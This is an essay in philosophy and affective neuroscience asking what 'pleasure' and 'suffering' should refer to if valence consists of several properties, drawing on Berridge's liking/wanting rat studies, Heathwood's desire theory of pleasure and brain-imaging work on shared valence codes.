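# What "pleasure" and "suffering" should refer to if valence is several properties

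## Hedonism and the several things called valence

Hedonism, in ethics, is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. A hedonist can still call friendship, knowledge or money good, but only because they bring pleasure or prevent suffering. Psychological hedonism is the empirical claim that only pleasure and pain move people to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asserted both views in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The two are independent, since someone can think that people pursue many things besides pleasure and still think that only pleasure is good in itself.

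Neither claim settles what pleasure is. Many hedonists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought it was one simple feature of experience that everyone knows firsthand. Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, looked for that constant feature in his own pleasures and didn't find it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005). A present-day hedonist might turn to affective science, the study of emotion, mood and feeling, and its concept of valence. Valence is the positive or negative character of an affective state, and researchers usually treat it as one scale from unpleasant to pleasant. If valence is a single property, pleasure can be its positive side and suffering its negative side. If it is several properties, and a state can have one without the others, hedonists have to say which of them their doctrine is about.

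An ordinary meal involves all the candidates for valence. Someone comes home hungry and smells soup. The smell pulls her towards the kitchen, and this pull is the wanting component, which neuroscientists call incentive salience. It differs from a considered desire, because a dieter can feel the pull of a cake that, on reflection, she doesn't want to eat. When the soup reaches her tongue, her brain produces a hedonic reaction, the liking component, which she may or may not consciously feel. Some part of her mind also represents the soup as good for her. This is the evaluative component, and it need not be a judgement in words. She also consciously experiences the taste as pleasant. On one view, the brain constructs this feeling from simpler bodily and conceptual ingredients.

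A hungry eater has no reason to distinguish these properties, because they occur at nearly the same time and are all positive. Their timing still differs somewhat. The pleasantness of a taste changes with the eater's nutritional state, and wanting seems to be stronger as a meal approaches, while liking seems to be stronger during it.

### How researchers use the word

"Valence" entered psychology as a doubtful translation of *Aufforderungscharakter*, the German psychologist Kurt Lewin's word for the power of things to invite or repel an action. Edward Tolman proposed the English term in 1932, and it first applied to objects in the environment. *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti, 2005) traces how it spread to more than half a dozen other uses, which emotion theorists often leave undefined.

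| Use | What makes something "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| Object valence | The object attracts |
| Behaviour valence | The organism approaches |
| Affect valence | The experience feels good |
| Facial valence | The face expresses a good feeling |
| Evaluation valence | The subject appraises something as good |
| Goal-based valence | A goal is met, or the state is one the subject tries to keep |
| Adaptive valence | A brain system tags something as biologically valuable |
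| Moral valence | The emotion is virtuous, or the thing is morally good |
| Emotion valence | The emotion as a whole counts as positive, on any of the grounds above |

These uses can give one emotion opposite signs. Aaron Ben-Ze'ev classes compassion as negative because it rests on an evaluation of someone's condition as bad, while Richard Lazarus's definition makes it positive because it benefits a relationship. Anger usually feels unpleasant but drives people towards its object. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson defined positive emotions by approach and also took approach to be intrinsically pleasant. He conceded that his model did not fit contentment, which feels pleasant but doesn't drive people towards anything in particular.

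None of this proves that there are several properties. We call a diet, a complexion and a person healthy, yet health is still one property, because a healthy diet produces it and a healthy complexion is a sign of it. "Valence" could work the same way, referring primarily to pleasant feeling and applying to other things because they cause or indicate it. Colombetti accepts much of this. She writes that the other uses often classify a state as positive or negative by how it feels. But she gives two reasons for denying that feeling can be the brute fact on which those uses rest.

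The philosopher Louis Charland argues that how good an experience feels depends partly on how the subject attends to it, so there is no fixed amount of pleasantness for the subject to detect. Mixed feelings pose another problem for measuring valence on a single scale. When your best friend gets the job you wanted, you may feel both glad and sorry. If you alternate between the two feelings, a single scale can record each moment, but if you feel both at once, no point on the scale describes your experience.

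Laboratory work also conflates different meanings of valence. A recent experiment, *Nocturnal exposure to a preferred ambient scent does not affect dream emotionality*, measured valence with three pairs of adjectives (displeased–pleased, sad–glad, depressed–happy), each on a nine-point scale. It gives hedonic tone, pleasure–displeasure and approach–avoidance as alternative names for this one dimension, but the adjectives all describe feelings and don't measure approach.

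*We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* (Walle and Dukes, 2023) reports an anonymous survey of researchers, distributed through the editorial boards of three journals and several mailing lists, one of them for philosophers. Asked to pick one of five characterisations of valence from the literature, 79% of the 175 respondents chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". The same respondents also rated each characterisation from 0 to 100. Congruence with one's goals received a mean of 40.04, and a tendency to approach or avoid received 40.18. Of the respondents, 71% rated at least three of the five characterisations above 10, and 34% rated all five that high. They also disagreed about whether valence is one dimension or more.

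Walle and Dukes call the survey informal, and it is only weak evidence. They report no response rate, and people with strong views about valence may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole field. A rating of 40 is hard to interpret. It could mean "this is part of what valence is", "this usually goes along with valence", or "I am not sure", and a threshold of 10 out of 100 is easy to meet. The survey does show that many specialists who named feeling as the best single answer would not rule out the others. A hedonist could fairly cite the 79% as support. But these are opinions about a concept, and 175 people could all be wrong about how many properties underlie it. Walle and Dukes treat the idea that valence has several parts as something still to confirm, and suggest factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which measurements vary together.

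### Whether pleasure is a natural kind

Philosophers have mostly approached the unity of pleasure through the heterogeneity problem, which is that the pleasures of a massage, a good book and a video game seem, on introspection, to have no feeling in common. Some conclude that pleasures are united by an attitude of the subject, such as wanting the experience. Others maintain that pleasures do share a feeling. Broi (2022), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, argues that this debate has stalled because introspection cannot settle it. Nobody can separate the smell from the taste in a strawberry's flavour by introspecting, though both contribute to it, so failing to isolate a feeling of pleasure is little evidence that none exists.

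He proposes to ask whether pleasure is a natural kind, meaning a category based on the structure of the world and not only on our interests. Natural kinds support generalisations, so what a chemist learns about one sample of gold is evidence about the next. On the philosopher Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that regularly occur together because some underlying mechanism produces them, even if the kind has no strict essence.

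Broi lists such a cluster for pleasure. Pleasure is conscious and feels like something. People want it to occur and continue, and they appraise it positively, which guides what they do later. It also seems to be good and to give them reasons to act. Most philosophical theories treat one of these properties as the essence of pleasure and have trouble explaining the others. For example, it is hard to explain why we want pleasure if its essence is a feeling, or why it feels like anything if its essence is being desired. The natural-kind approach is to look for a mechanism, presumably in the brain, that would cause these properties to occur together.

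The evidence is mixed on whether valence is one kind or several. The same brain areas take part in many different pleasant experiences. Some researchers interpret this as a "neural common currency", which would favour a single kind. Yet wanting can occur without liking, as in addiction. Broi thinks it is too early to say, while the philosopher Peter Carruthers has argued that valence is one kind. The opposite possibility is fragmentation, which Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers have studied across the sciences. In fragmentation, a term thought to name one property turns out to apply to several, and none of them has a better claim to it than the rest. Showing that wanting and liking can separate does not meet this last condition, because "pleasure" might have referred to liking all along, with wanting usually occurring alongside it. So valence may be fragmented, but nobody has established that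 it is.

Broi closes by asking what would follow if pleasure were not a natural kind. That could be a reason for eliminativism, the proposal to replace the term with more exact ones. He thinks it would also cast doubt on hedonism and on classical utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as they can. Philosophers might then look for natural kinds that overlap with what we call pleasure.

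This inference has a gap, because things can exist without forming a natural kind. A weed is roughly a plant that somebody does not want where it is growing. Weeds are not a natural kind, but gardens are full of them. A hedonist could say that pleasure is also real but has a boundary that reflects human interests. But hedonists hold that pleasure is good in itself, however people classify it, and it would be odd for that sort of value to start and stop at a line that people drew for their own convenience.

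### How words get their referents

There are two basic accounts of how a word gets its referent, the thing or property it picks out. On the descriptive account, speakers associate a description with the word, and it refers to whatever fits. On the causal account, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed for words like "gold", people first fix the reference by contact with samples, and the word then covers everything with the same underlying nature. Later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones, so they can talk about gold without knowing that its atomic number is 79, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical–causal theories* (1998) explains, and even while holding false beliefs about it.

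The choice affects whether "pleasure" could refer to something unfelt. If the word refers to whatever fits the description "the kind of feeling people are glad to have", then a brain reaction that nobody feels cannot be pleasure, whatever neuroscience discovers about it. If children instead learn the word from sweets, hugs and play, and it refers to whatever underlying state those share, that state could turn out to sometimes occur unfelt. But samples alone do not fully settle what a word refers to. A gold nugget is also a sample of metal, so the people naming it need some idea of what sort of thing they mean to name. Similarly, the bowl of soup is a sample of liking, wanting, evaluation and conscious feeling all at once, and pointing at it does not determine which of these "pleasure" refers to.

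### Questions, answers and tests

The question of what "pleasure" should refer to combines three questions that can have different answers: what the word refers to now, what a hedonist should value, and what target people should give a machine that is supposed to promote pleasure. For example, "pleasure" might now refer to liking, felt or unfelt, while every reason for being a hedonist concerns felt pleasantness. Hedonists should then restate their doctrine in terms of felt pleasantness, but the word's definition would not need to change.

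The designer of a machine has to define valence precisely enough to compute it, but a precise definition can still leave out something important. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, a recent paper on depression, defines valence as the output of an agent's objective function, the rule by which the agent scores its situation. The output is a single number, and whether it is above or below zero makes no difference in that framework. A hedonist needs a meaningful zero to distinguish a life of mild pleasure, which is good, from a life of mild suffering, which is bad.

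If valence does consist of several properties, there are four main answers to what the hedonist's words should pick out:

- One component. "Pleasure" refers to liking, say, or to conscious feeling, and the others are causes, effects or companions of it.
- Any of them. This is the disjunctive reading, on which the word applies when at least one of the properties is present, so that craving without enjoyment would count as pleasure.
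- A weighted combination. Pleasure is a sum of the components, each multiplied by a weight, and somebody has to justify the weights.
- Nothing. This is an error theory: "pleasure" names nothing real, so claims that something is pleasant are never true.

A candidate for what "pleasure" refers to should fit ordinary use, at least roughly. If it implies that people enjoying a hot bath feel no pleasure, or that an addict in joyless craving does, that counts heavily against it as an account of what the word refers to now. Some misfit is tolerable, since ordinary use can be mistaken, as it was when people called whales fish. A candidate should also mark a real property, one that explains things and supports generalisations, so it matters whether pleasure is a natural kind. A list of unrelated states could match everyday speech perfectly and still fail the second test.

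The remaining test is whether the candidate is what the arguments for hedonism show to be good, and different arguments support different candidates. Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* starts from the extent of moral disagreement. He reasons that so many moral beliefs must be false that people should keep only those they formed by a reliable process. He thinks the one such process left is introspection of one's own experience, which reveals that pleasure is good. If he is right, what is good must be open to introspection, so his argument gives no support to counting an unfelt liking reaction as good.

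An older argument for hedonism starts from motivation. People want only pleasure and the absence of pain for their own sake, what they want for its own sake is what has value, and so only pleasure has value. This argument requires that people seek pleasure, but not that they can introspect it. It does not follow that the wanting component of valence is what has value, since wanting something is different from the thing wanted. But if "pleasure" means liking, the premise that people want only pleasure for its own sake is doubtful if the brain's wanting system can pull them towards things they will not like.

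Both arguments have critics. Joe Carlsmith rejects the idea that we have special access to the goodness of pleasure but not to other values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hedonism warns against sliding between two senses of "quality", because showing that pleasure has a felt quality does not show that it has quality in the sense of value. The test doesn't require settling these disputes, since it concerns only what each argument would support if it succeeded. A hedonist who relies on introspection but also counts unfelt reactions as pleasure needs a further argument for the unfelt ones.

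## Rats that seek what they do not enjoy: liking and wanting

The claim that a brain can want what it doesn't like comes mostly from experiments on rats. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Animals given dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stop working for food, much as undrugged animals do when the food stops coming, and the neuroscientist Roy Wise inferred that the drugs had removed the pleasure of food. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that he mostly believed this too, until he began to measure rats' pleasure in a way that didn't depend on how hard they worked.

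### Faces and effort

In the taste reactivity test, experimenters judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face, much as parents do when a baby tries a new food. They implant a thin tube that opens into the rat's mouth, let the rat recover, and then pump in a solution, so the rat tastes it without having to do anything. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, for example, Murata and Berridge (2026) infused one millilitre of weak sugar water over a minute, filmed the rat's face from below with a mirror, and scored the video frame by frame. Tongue protrusions and paw licks count as liking, while gapes, head shakes and chin rubs count as disgust. Apes, monkeys and human infants make similar faces at sweet and bitter tastes.

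Experimenters measure wanting by how quickly an animal runs down a runway to get a reward, how often it pokes its nose into a hole, how much it eats, and whether it climbs over an obstacle. They also look at how it responds to cues. Rats will approach and nibble a lever that has signalled sugar, and they will work just to hear a sound that used to accompany a reward. This attraction to cues is typical of incentive salience, which dopamine drives and which often comes in short bursts when a cue appears.

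A considered desire relies on memories of a goal and expectations about what an action will bring, but incentive salience can change without either. In one experiment Berridge describes, a lever signalled a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it, although every squirt so far had disgusted them. If the rats had relied on their memories, they would still have avoided the lever.

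### Changing one without the other

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum. Rats with this sort of damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve even with food in reach unless someone feeds them artificially. The rats still made normal liking faces when sugar water flowed into their mouths, and they reacted normally to bitter quinine. Their reactions to a taste still shifted toward dislike after aversion training, and diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats, still increased their liking reactions.

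Raising dopamine increases wanting without changing liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons, which raised the dopamine there by 70%. The mice were more motivated to get a sweet reward in a runway test, but their filmed reactions to sucrose showed no increase in liking. In rats, electrodes that promote dopamine release likewise caused intense wanting to eat without increasing liking.

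Other chemicals can increase liking, but only at small sites that Berridge and his colleagues call hedonic hotspots. One, in the nucleus accumbens, is about a cubic millimetre in volume. According to a 2015 review, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, an opioid drug injected there tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. In a similar-sized "coldspot" further back, the same drug reduced those reactions. Yet injections anywhere in that part of the accumbens, including the coldspot, made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual.

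Researchers have found other hotspots in the ventral pallidum, the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the brainstem. Murata and Berridge recently found one in the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives information about smells. Three drugs each increased liking for sugar in 13 rats with injections near the middle of the tubercle. None did in 12 rats with injections further to the side, and one of the drugs, an opioid, slightly reduced liking there. None of the drugs made the rats lick before the sugar arrived, so the hotspot seems to amplify a reaction that a taste sets off rather than produce one by itself. The hotspots also seem to depend on each other. If experimenters suppress one while stimulating another, liking no longer rises, though wanting sometimes does. Berridge suggests that this dependence may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

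### The rod that gives shocks

The rats described so far wanted things they also liked at least somewhat. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats pursue something painful. They made neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them through an implanted fibre. In one experiment, rats could choose between sugar and intravenous cocaine. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to light, chose each about equally often. The other rats came to prefer whichever reward was paired with the laser, and by the fourth day they chose it 87% of the time.

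In another experiment, the laser came on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified metal rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice, then kept away and often kicked bedding towards it, a defence against threats. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock just as the control rats did, but came back within seconds or minutes. Many of them chewed the rod. When the experimenters put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly.

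Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and asked which neurons were responsible. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors worked about as well as stimulating all types together. Sessions ended once a rat had taken 20 shocks, but both groups still averaged about 14 a day over three days, compared with fewer than two for the controls. On the fourth day the laser stayed off, and both averages fell to three shocks or fewer.

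The laser might have dulled the pain, but the rats' flinching counts against this, as does how quickly they began to avoid the rod once the laser was off. They seem to have learned that the rod was painful while they were still going back to it. A more serious alternative is that the rats put up with the shocks to get the laser. A 2024 experiment, *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, found that rats would lick an empty bottle to earn stimulation of the central amygdala, so the stimulation can be rewarding on its own.

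Nguyen and Berridge tested whether the rats were after the laser by letting them earn it without shocks. Some worked hard for it, but others never did, and these had taken nearly as many shocks as the rest. There were only eleven rats in this second group, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The layout of the cage provides better evidence. A rat that was after the laser could have sat just beside the rod and received it without shocks, but none did. A dummy rod that delivered the laser but no shocks attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted the controls.

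Oddly, the dummy rod result suggests that the shocks made the rod more attractive. One proposal is that the amygdala stimulation gives intense incentive salience to whatever the rat associates with a strong event, whether pleasant or moderately unpleasant. Nguyen and Berridge think it is more accurate to say that the rats wanted the rod, as they would want a lever that signals sugar, than to say that they wanted the shocks.

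### Wanting without liking in people

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, apply the same distinction to drugs. They argue that repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system of susceptible people over-reactive to the drug and its cues, and that it can stay that way for months or years after the person quits. The sight of a pipe or a bar can then trigger a surge of wanting, even if the person likes the drug no more than before, or less. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, and why some keep taking a drug they no longer expect to enjoy.

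People can also say how much they like something, so the human evidence doesn't rest on interpreting faces. Suppressing dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want more of a drug or food, but not of how much they like it. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and patients who were apathetic about rewards still rated sugar and milkshakes normally. Some newer Parkinson's medications stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and Berridge reports that 15% or more of patients taking them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue hobbies. The patients don't seem to get more pleasure from these activities, and the compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

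In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. One button delivered saline, and the other delivered a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or detectable change in heart function. The users called both buttons worthless and often insisted that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They reported neither pleasure nor a desire for that button in particular.

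George Koob and his colleagues think instead that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, the drugs bring them relief as well as satisfying an urge. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for this reason, and they cite a finding that some people with alcohol use disorder still enjoy drinking. So addiction is not always wanting without liking. But the point here requires only that the two sometimes separate, and the Parkinson's patients show that they do, in both directions.

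### Doubts about the faces

Not every measure of a rat's pleasure agrees with the faces. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when experimenters dilute the sugar, so many researchers treat burst length as a sign of how good the drink tastes. A 2024 review, *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, reports that drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the sugar tasted weaker, which would support Wise's old view. A defender of the faces could reply that a rat has to keep licking to make a long burst, so a drug that weakens its motivation would shorten the burst however the sugar tasted, whereas tasting sugar through a tube requires no such effort. That reply seems reasonable, but it is equally possible that the faces don't reveal a modest loss of pleasure, though the human ratings agree with the faces.

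It is also uncertain whether the rats feel anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a subjective feeling and that verbal reports are the best evidence of one, so he assumes that animals' reactions are unconscious until somebody shows otherwise. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain about other people's feelings either, and that demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. But he doesn't claim that the rats' facial expressions prove they feel anything. He writes 'liking' in quotation marks when he means the underlying process, whether or not it is conscious. The experiments can therefore show that liking and wanting are separate processes even if rats feel nothing, but then they would be poor evidence about felt pleasure.

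Berridge also co-authored most of the rat studies described here. More work from laboratories that started with other views would strengthen the case.

### Could "pleasure" refer to wanting?

If "pleasure" refers to incentive salience, a rat climbing over a barrier towards an electric shock is feeling pleasure. So is a patient who gambles compulsively without enjoying it, while a patient who rates a milkshake as delicious but feels no urge to drink it is not. The ordinary use of the word would then be wrong about the central cases of pleasure. Incentive salience is clearly a real property that explains behaviour, but it isn't what people mean by "pleasure".

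Some philosophers define pleasure by desire, and the experiments might seem to refute them. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood 2006) gives the most careful version of this view, for sensory pleasures such as the warmth of sunbathing or the taste of beer. On Heathwood's theory, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject desires at that time, intrinsically (for its own sake) and de re (of that very sensation), that it be occurring then.

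Heathwood arrives at each part of this formula through a problem case. Someone who cleans a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant. So the desire must be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake. Someone else craves the Froot Loops of his childhood, buys a box and finds them far too sweet. He wanted that kind of taste for its own sake, and he got it, but he didn't enjoy it. So the desire must be de re, meaning that it is about this very sensation and not just any sensation of that kind. It must also exist at the same time as the sensation. Heathwood uses "desire" to mean simply favouring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", and he thinks people can favour what they already have.

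Incentive salience is a poor match for the desire in Heathwood's theory. It pulls an animal towards a reward or its cue, usually before the reward arrives. The rats at the shock rod were attracted to an object. They would be a counterexample only if they favoured the sensation of the shock, for its own sake, while they felt it, and their flinching suggests that they didn't. The shocks do seem to have made the rod more attractive, and some rats kept chewing it while the current flowed. But a shock can make a rod more attractive to a rat without the rat favouring the shock, just as advertising can make a person want a car without wanting the advertising. The cocaine users aren't a counterexample either, because their dose was too small to give them a sensation to favour.

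The rats without dopamine are harder for Heathwood to explain. They never sought food, but they made normal liking faces when sugar reached their tongues. If they enjoyed the sugar, his theory requires that they desired its taste while they had it. He can say that they did and cite the faces as evidence, but he can't then rely on the ordinary signs of desire in animals. In a footnote, he argues that the animals capable of pleasure also have desires, and his example is a rat that runs to a trap because it wants the cheese. Rats without dopamine wouldn't run to the trap. He therefore needs a desire for the taste during the tasting, which is a different state from wanting to get the cheese.

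The experiments therefore don't refute Heathwood's theory, but they make it look less like a theory about wanting. He leaves desire undefined and argues that someone who intrinsically desires a sensation must also be attracted to it, like it and find it pleasant. If no brain process for seeking things corresponds to this kind of desire, the best match for it may be something close to liking.

Heathwood's theory also has a drawback for hedonists. It implies that a sensation is pleasant because the person feeling it wants it at the time, whereas most people would say that they want it because it is pleasant. He admits that this is less intuitive, but thinks it is worth accepting because the theory explains what different pleasures have in common and why unpleasantness is their opposite. He adds that the theory makes a form of hedonism into a version of the view that value lies in satisfying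 desires. Someone who became a hedonist because of how pleasure feels may be reluctant to accept that the feeling counts only because she favours it.

### A different division of the brain's signals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a learning system, draws the distinction differently. He uses "valence" for a signal attached to a thought that determines whether the person keeps the thought or acts on it. He calls pleasure and displeasure "hedonic tone", a separate signal that helps set and train valence. During a massage, hedonic tone is high, and the brain learns to assign high valence to thoughts of massages. A week later, the thought of booking one is attractive, although nothing pleasant is happening yet.

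In Byrnes's model, the valence of a thought is a weighted average of current hedonic tone and the brain's learned guess about the thought's value. When a cold person gets up to fetch a sweater, the thought of fetching it has positive valence even though their hedonic tone is negative, because the learned guess outweighs the discomfort. So wanting without liking happens in everyday life, without addiction or laser stimulation. Byrnes's valence is also broader than incentive salience, since it covers considered plans as well as the pull of a cue.

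If a neuroscientist one day finds a single signal for valence in Byrnes's sense, it would show what the brain is disposed to pursue. A hedonist who promoted that signal as pleasure would be promoting the wrong thing. She should look for hedonic tone, which is close to Berridge's liking. The two divisions differ on how motivation works, but both separate it from pleasure. Byrnes doubts that everyday words correspond neatly to signals in the brain, and he offers this part of his model tentatively.

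### Could "pleasure" refer to liking?

Liking fits the ordinary use of "pleasure" much better than wanting does. Someone who has eaten enough and doesn't want another mouthful can still enjoy the one in her mouth. The Parkinson's patients with their milkshakes seem to have had pleasure without much craving. An ordinary meal is still worth having without the craving, but craving without liking leaves us with something like the rats at the shock rod. Liking also looks like a real property, since several chemicals affect it at a connected set of sites, and the faces that express it are similar in rats, monkeys and babies. But the animal evidence is nearly all about sweet tastes, and nobody has shown that the same hotspots are responsible for the pleasure of finishing a novel.

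One objection is that liking by itself doesn't motivate anyone. The rats without dopamine would have starved beside food whose taste they liked. It seems strange that the only good thing should be something an animal makes no effort to get. The objection is especially awkward for hedonists who argue that pleasure is good because everyone seeks it, since these rats liked the taste but didn't seek it.

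But people can fail to seek something good because their motivation is impaired. A person with depression may be unable to bring herself to phone a friend, yet enjoy the friend's visit. Most of us would conclude that the visit was good for her and that the problem was her motivation. The same goes for the apathetic patient and his milkshake.

Wanting without liking is a problem for preference utilitarians, who count whether people and animals get what they want instead of how much they enjoy or suffer. It seems absurd to give people things they want but won't enjoy. In the essay *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) agrees that liking should take priority over wanting, but thinks preference utilitarians can usually explain why. Drug users who crave another dose often wish they didn't, and this preference about their own preferences can outweigh the craving.

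That reply doesn't obviously help with rats, which may have no preferences about their preferences. Tomasik imagines a pig whose one overriding desire is to be tortured, and which is in agony the whole time. The shock-rod rats are a mild, real version of this case. He compares a brain to an electorate in which many subsystems vote on what to do. He would give most weight to what the hedonic subsystems felt, even if other parts of the brain outvoted them or the result was reversed before it reached behaviour. On this view, the rat's flinch counts for more than its return to the rod.

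The same approach deals with liking without wanting. A preference utilitarian who counts only what an animal pursues would find no value in sugar for a rat without dopamine. One who counts the preferences of the rat's hedonic subsystems would find some, because those subsystems responded well to the sugar even though the rat never went to get it. Tomasik notes that counting these preferences makes the preference view feel a lot like hedonism. He also takes seriously the risk that outsiders who claim to know what someone's neurons prefer could use that claim to override what the person says she wants.

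Hedonists can use the comparison with depression without adopting any of this. They can hold that liking is good whether or not anyone pursues it, and that wanting is useful because it usually leads us to things we like. They still have to explain why liking is good, if not because it is sought. The natural answer is that it feels good, but that doesn't apply to a liking reaction that nobody feels.

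## A common scale for tastes and pictures: pleasure as evaluation

The rat experiments were nearly all about taste. Hedonists also count the pleasure of looking at a landscape, and if they want to add it to the pleasure of a meal, the two need to share some property besides the name. Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, looked for such a common property in the brain. They scanned 16 people while they viewed 128 photographs, ranging from pleasant to very unpleasant. In the same session, the participants tasted sweet, sour, salty, bitter and tasteless solutions, 20 times each. They rated every picture and taste on separate seven-point scales for how positive and how negative it was.

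The overall activity of a brain region was a poor guide to these ratings. In the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just behind the eyes, activity rose with both positive and negative ratings. The researchers therefore compared patterns of activity within a region. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of tiny blocks, and the activity of a region's blocks during one picture makes up that picture's pattern. The researchers correlated the patterns for every pair of pictures, which gave 8,128 pairs per person. If a region encodes valence, two pictures that someone finds equally pleasant should produce similar patterns, even if one shows a puppy and the other a sunset. The patterns should also become less alike as the ratings move apart.

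The orbitofrontal cortex fitted this prediction best for pictures, and also fitted it for tastes. The crucial test compared responses to each picture with responses to each taste. Orbitofrontal patterns were more alike when the picture and the taste had similar ratings, so part of the pattern was the same whether the valence came from sight or taste. In the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects, patterns followed valence among pictures and among tastes, but a pleasant picture and a pleasant taste did not produce similar patterns.

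A finer search found shared patterns in the middle and outer parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the midcingulate cortex. The front of the insula and the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, which both process taste, tracked valence only for tastes, while the temporal pole and part of the striatum tracked it only for pictures.

The shared pattern was also somewhat similar across people. Using only other people's scans, the researchers could tell which of two valence ratings went with a participant's response to a picture 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They got 54% to 55% when they used patterns for pictures to classify tastes, or the reverse. These margins are small compared with the 80% accuracy they achieved when identifying the picture itself from the ventral temporal cortex.

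The study has two other limits. Participants knew they would rate each item a few seconds later, so the shared pattern might partly reflect preparing to rate it. A rating of "positive" could also mean either that the picture felt pleasant to look at or that it showed something good. For most pictures these go together, so the study can't separate them.

This experiment found both a shared code and sense-specific codes in the same 16 brains, so people on both sides of the debate over whether valence is one property or several can cite it. *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect* (Čeko, Kragel and colleagues, 2022) also reports both kinds of code, in 55 people and for unpleasant experiences only. The two sides disagree about which of the codes is valence.

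### One kind or two

Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, suggests that valence is a single psychological kind and a central part of every pain, pleasure, emotion, mood and felt desire. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, disagrees with him about what valence is but accepts that it is one kind, and summarises the evidence. The same network of brain areas responds to food, money, sights and touch, and to imagined pleasures as well as present ones. Paracetamol reduces the unpleasantness of both physical pain and hurt feelings, and also dulls pleasantness. People also use valence to choose between very different things. Someone deciding between a film and a restaurant can imagine each and choose whichever seems more pleasant. Carruthers thinks they could not compare the two pleasures unless the pleasures shared a property.

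As Barlassina says, none of this is conclusive. The network is supposed to include the anterior insula and the striatum, but in the study by Chikazoe and colleagues each of these areas tracked valence for only one sense, though with 16 participants the study could easily have missed a weak shared pattern. A drug can affect two different things, as alcohol impairs both speech and balance. The argument from choice is the most interesting, but being able to compare two things shows only that both have a place on some scale, not that they are one kind of thing. People can compare a haircut with a bag of apples by price, for example, even though these are different kinds of thing.

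Krzysztof Dolega's *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, listed in the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference in Utrecht (ESPP 2026), turns that point into a rival theory. "Amodal" means not tied to any one of the senses. Dolega argues that researchers have treated two kinds as one. The first is the valenced character of experience, such as the pleasantness of a taste, which depends on codes specific to each sense. The second is value, an abstract representation that the brain uses to compare options that otherwise have little in common. On his view, what other researchers call amodal valence is really value.

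He supports the claim about the senses with several findings. Patches of cells in the lining of the nose already respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant smells. Most of the brain responses that go with the valence of tastes do not occur for pictures. Even within vision, the responses to pleasant and unpleasant things depend on what kind of thing the person is looking at. People also find it harder to judge either colour or valence when the other varies. For the claim about value, he points out that researchers find amodal valence largely in the same areas where they find the value of options in choice experiments.

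This last step is the weak point. Chikazoe and colleagues used patterns because two things can activate the same region without sharing a code. Their warning applies to Dolega as much as to Carruthers. Even if pleasantness and choice value both involve the orbitofrontal cortex, they may be represented differently there. The sense-specific codes might also be early steps towards a single valence rather than the pleasantness itself. Chikazoe and colleagues suggest that these codes could help the brain weigh a thing's features before it evaluates the thing as a whole, and they leave open whether the codes produce distinct feelings.

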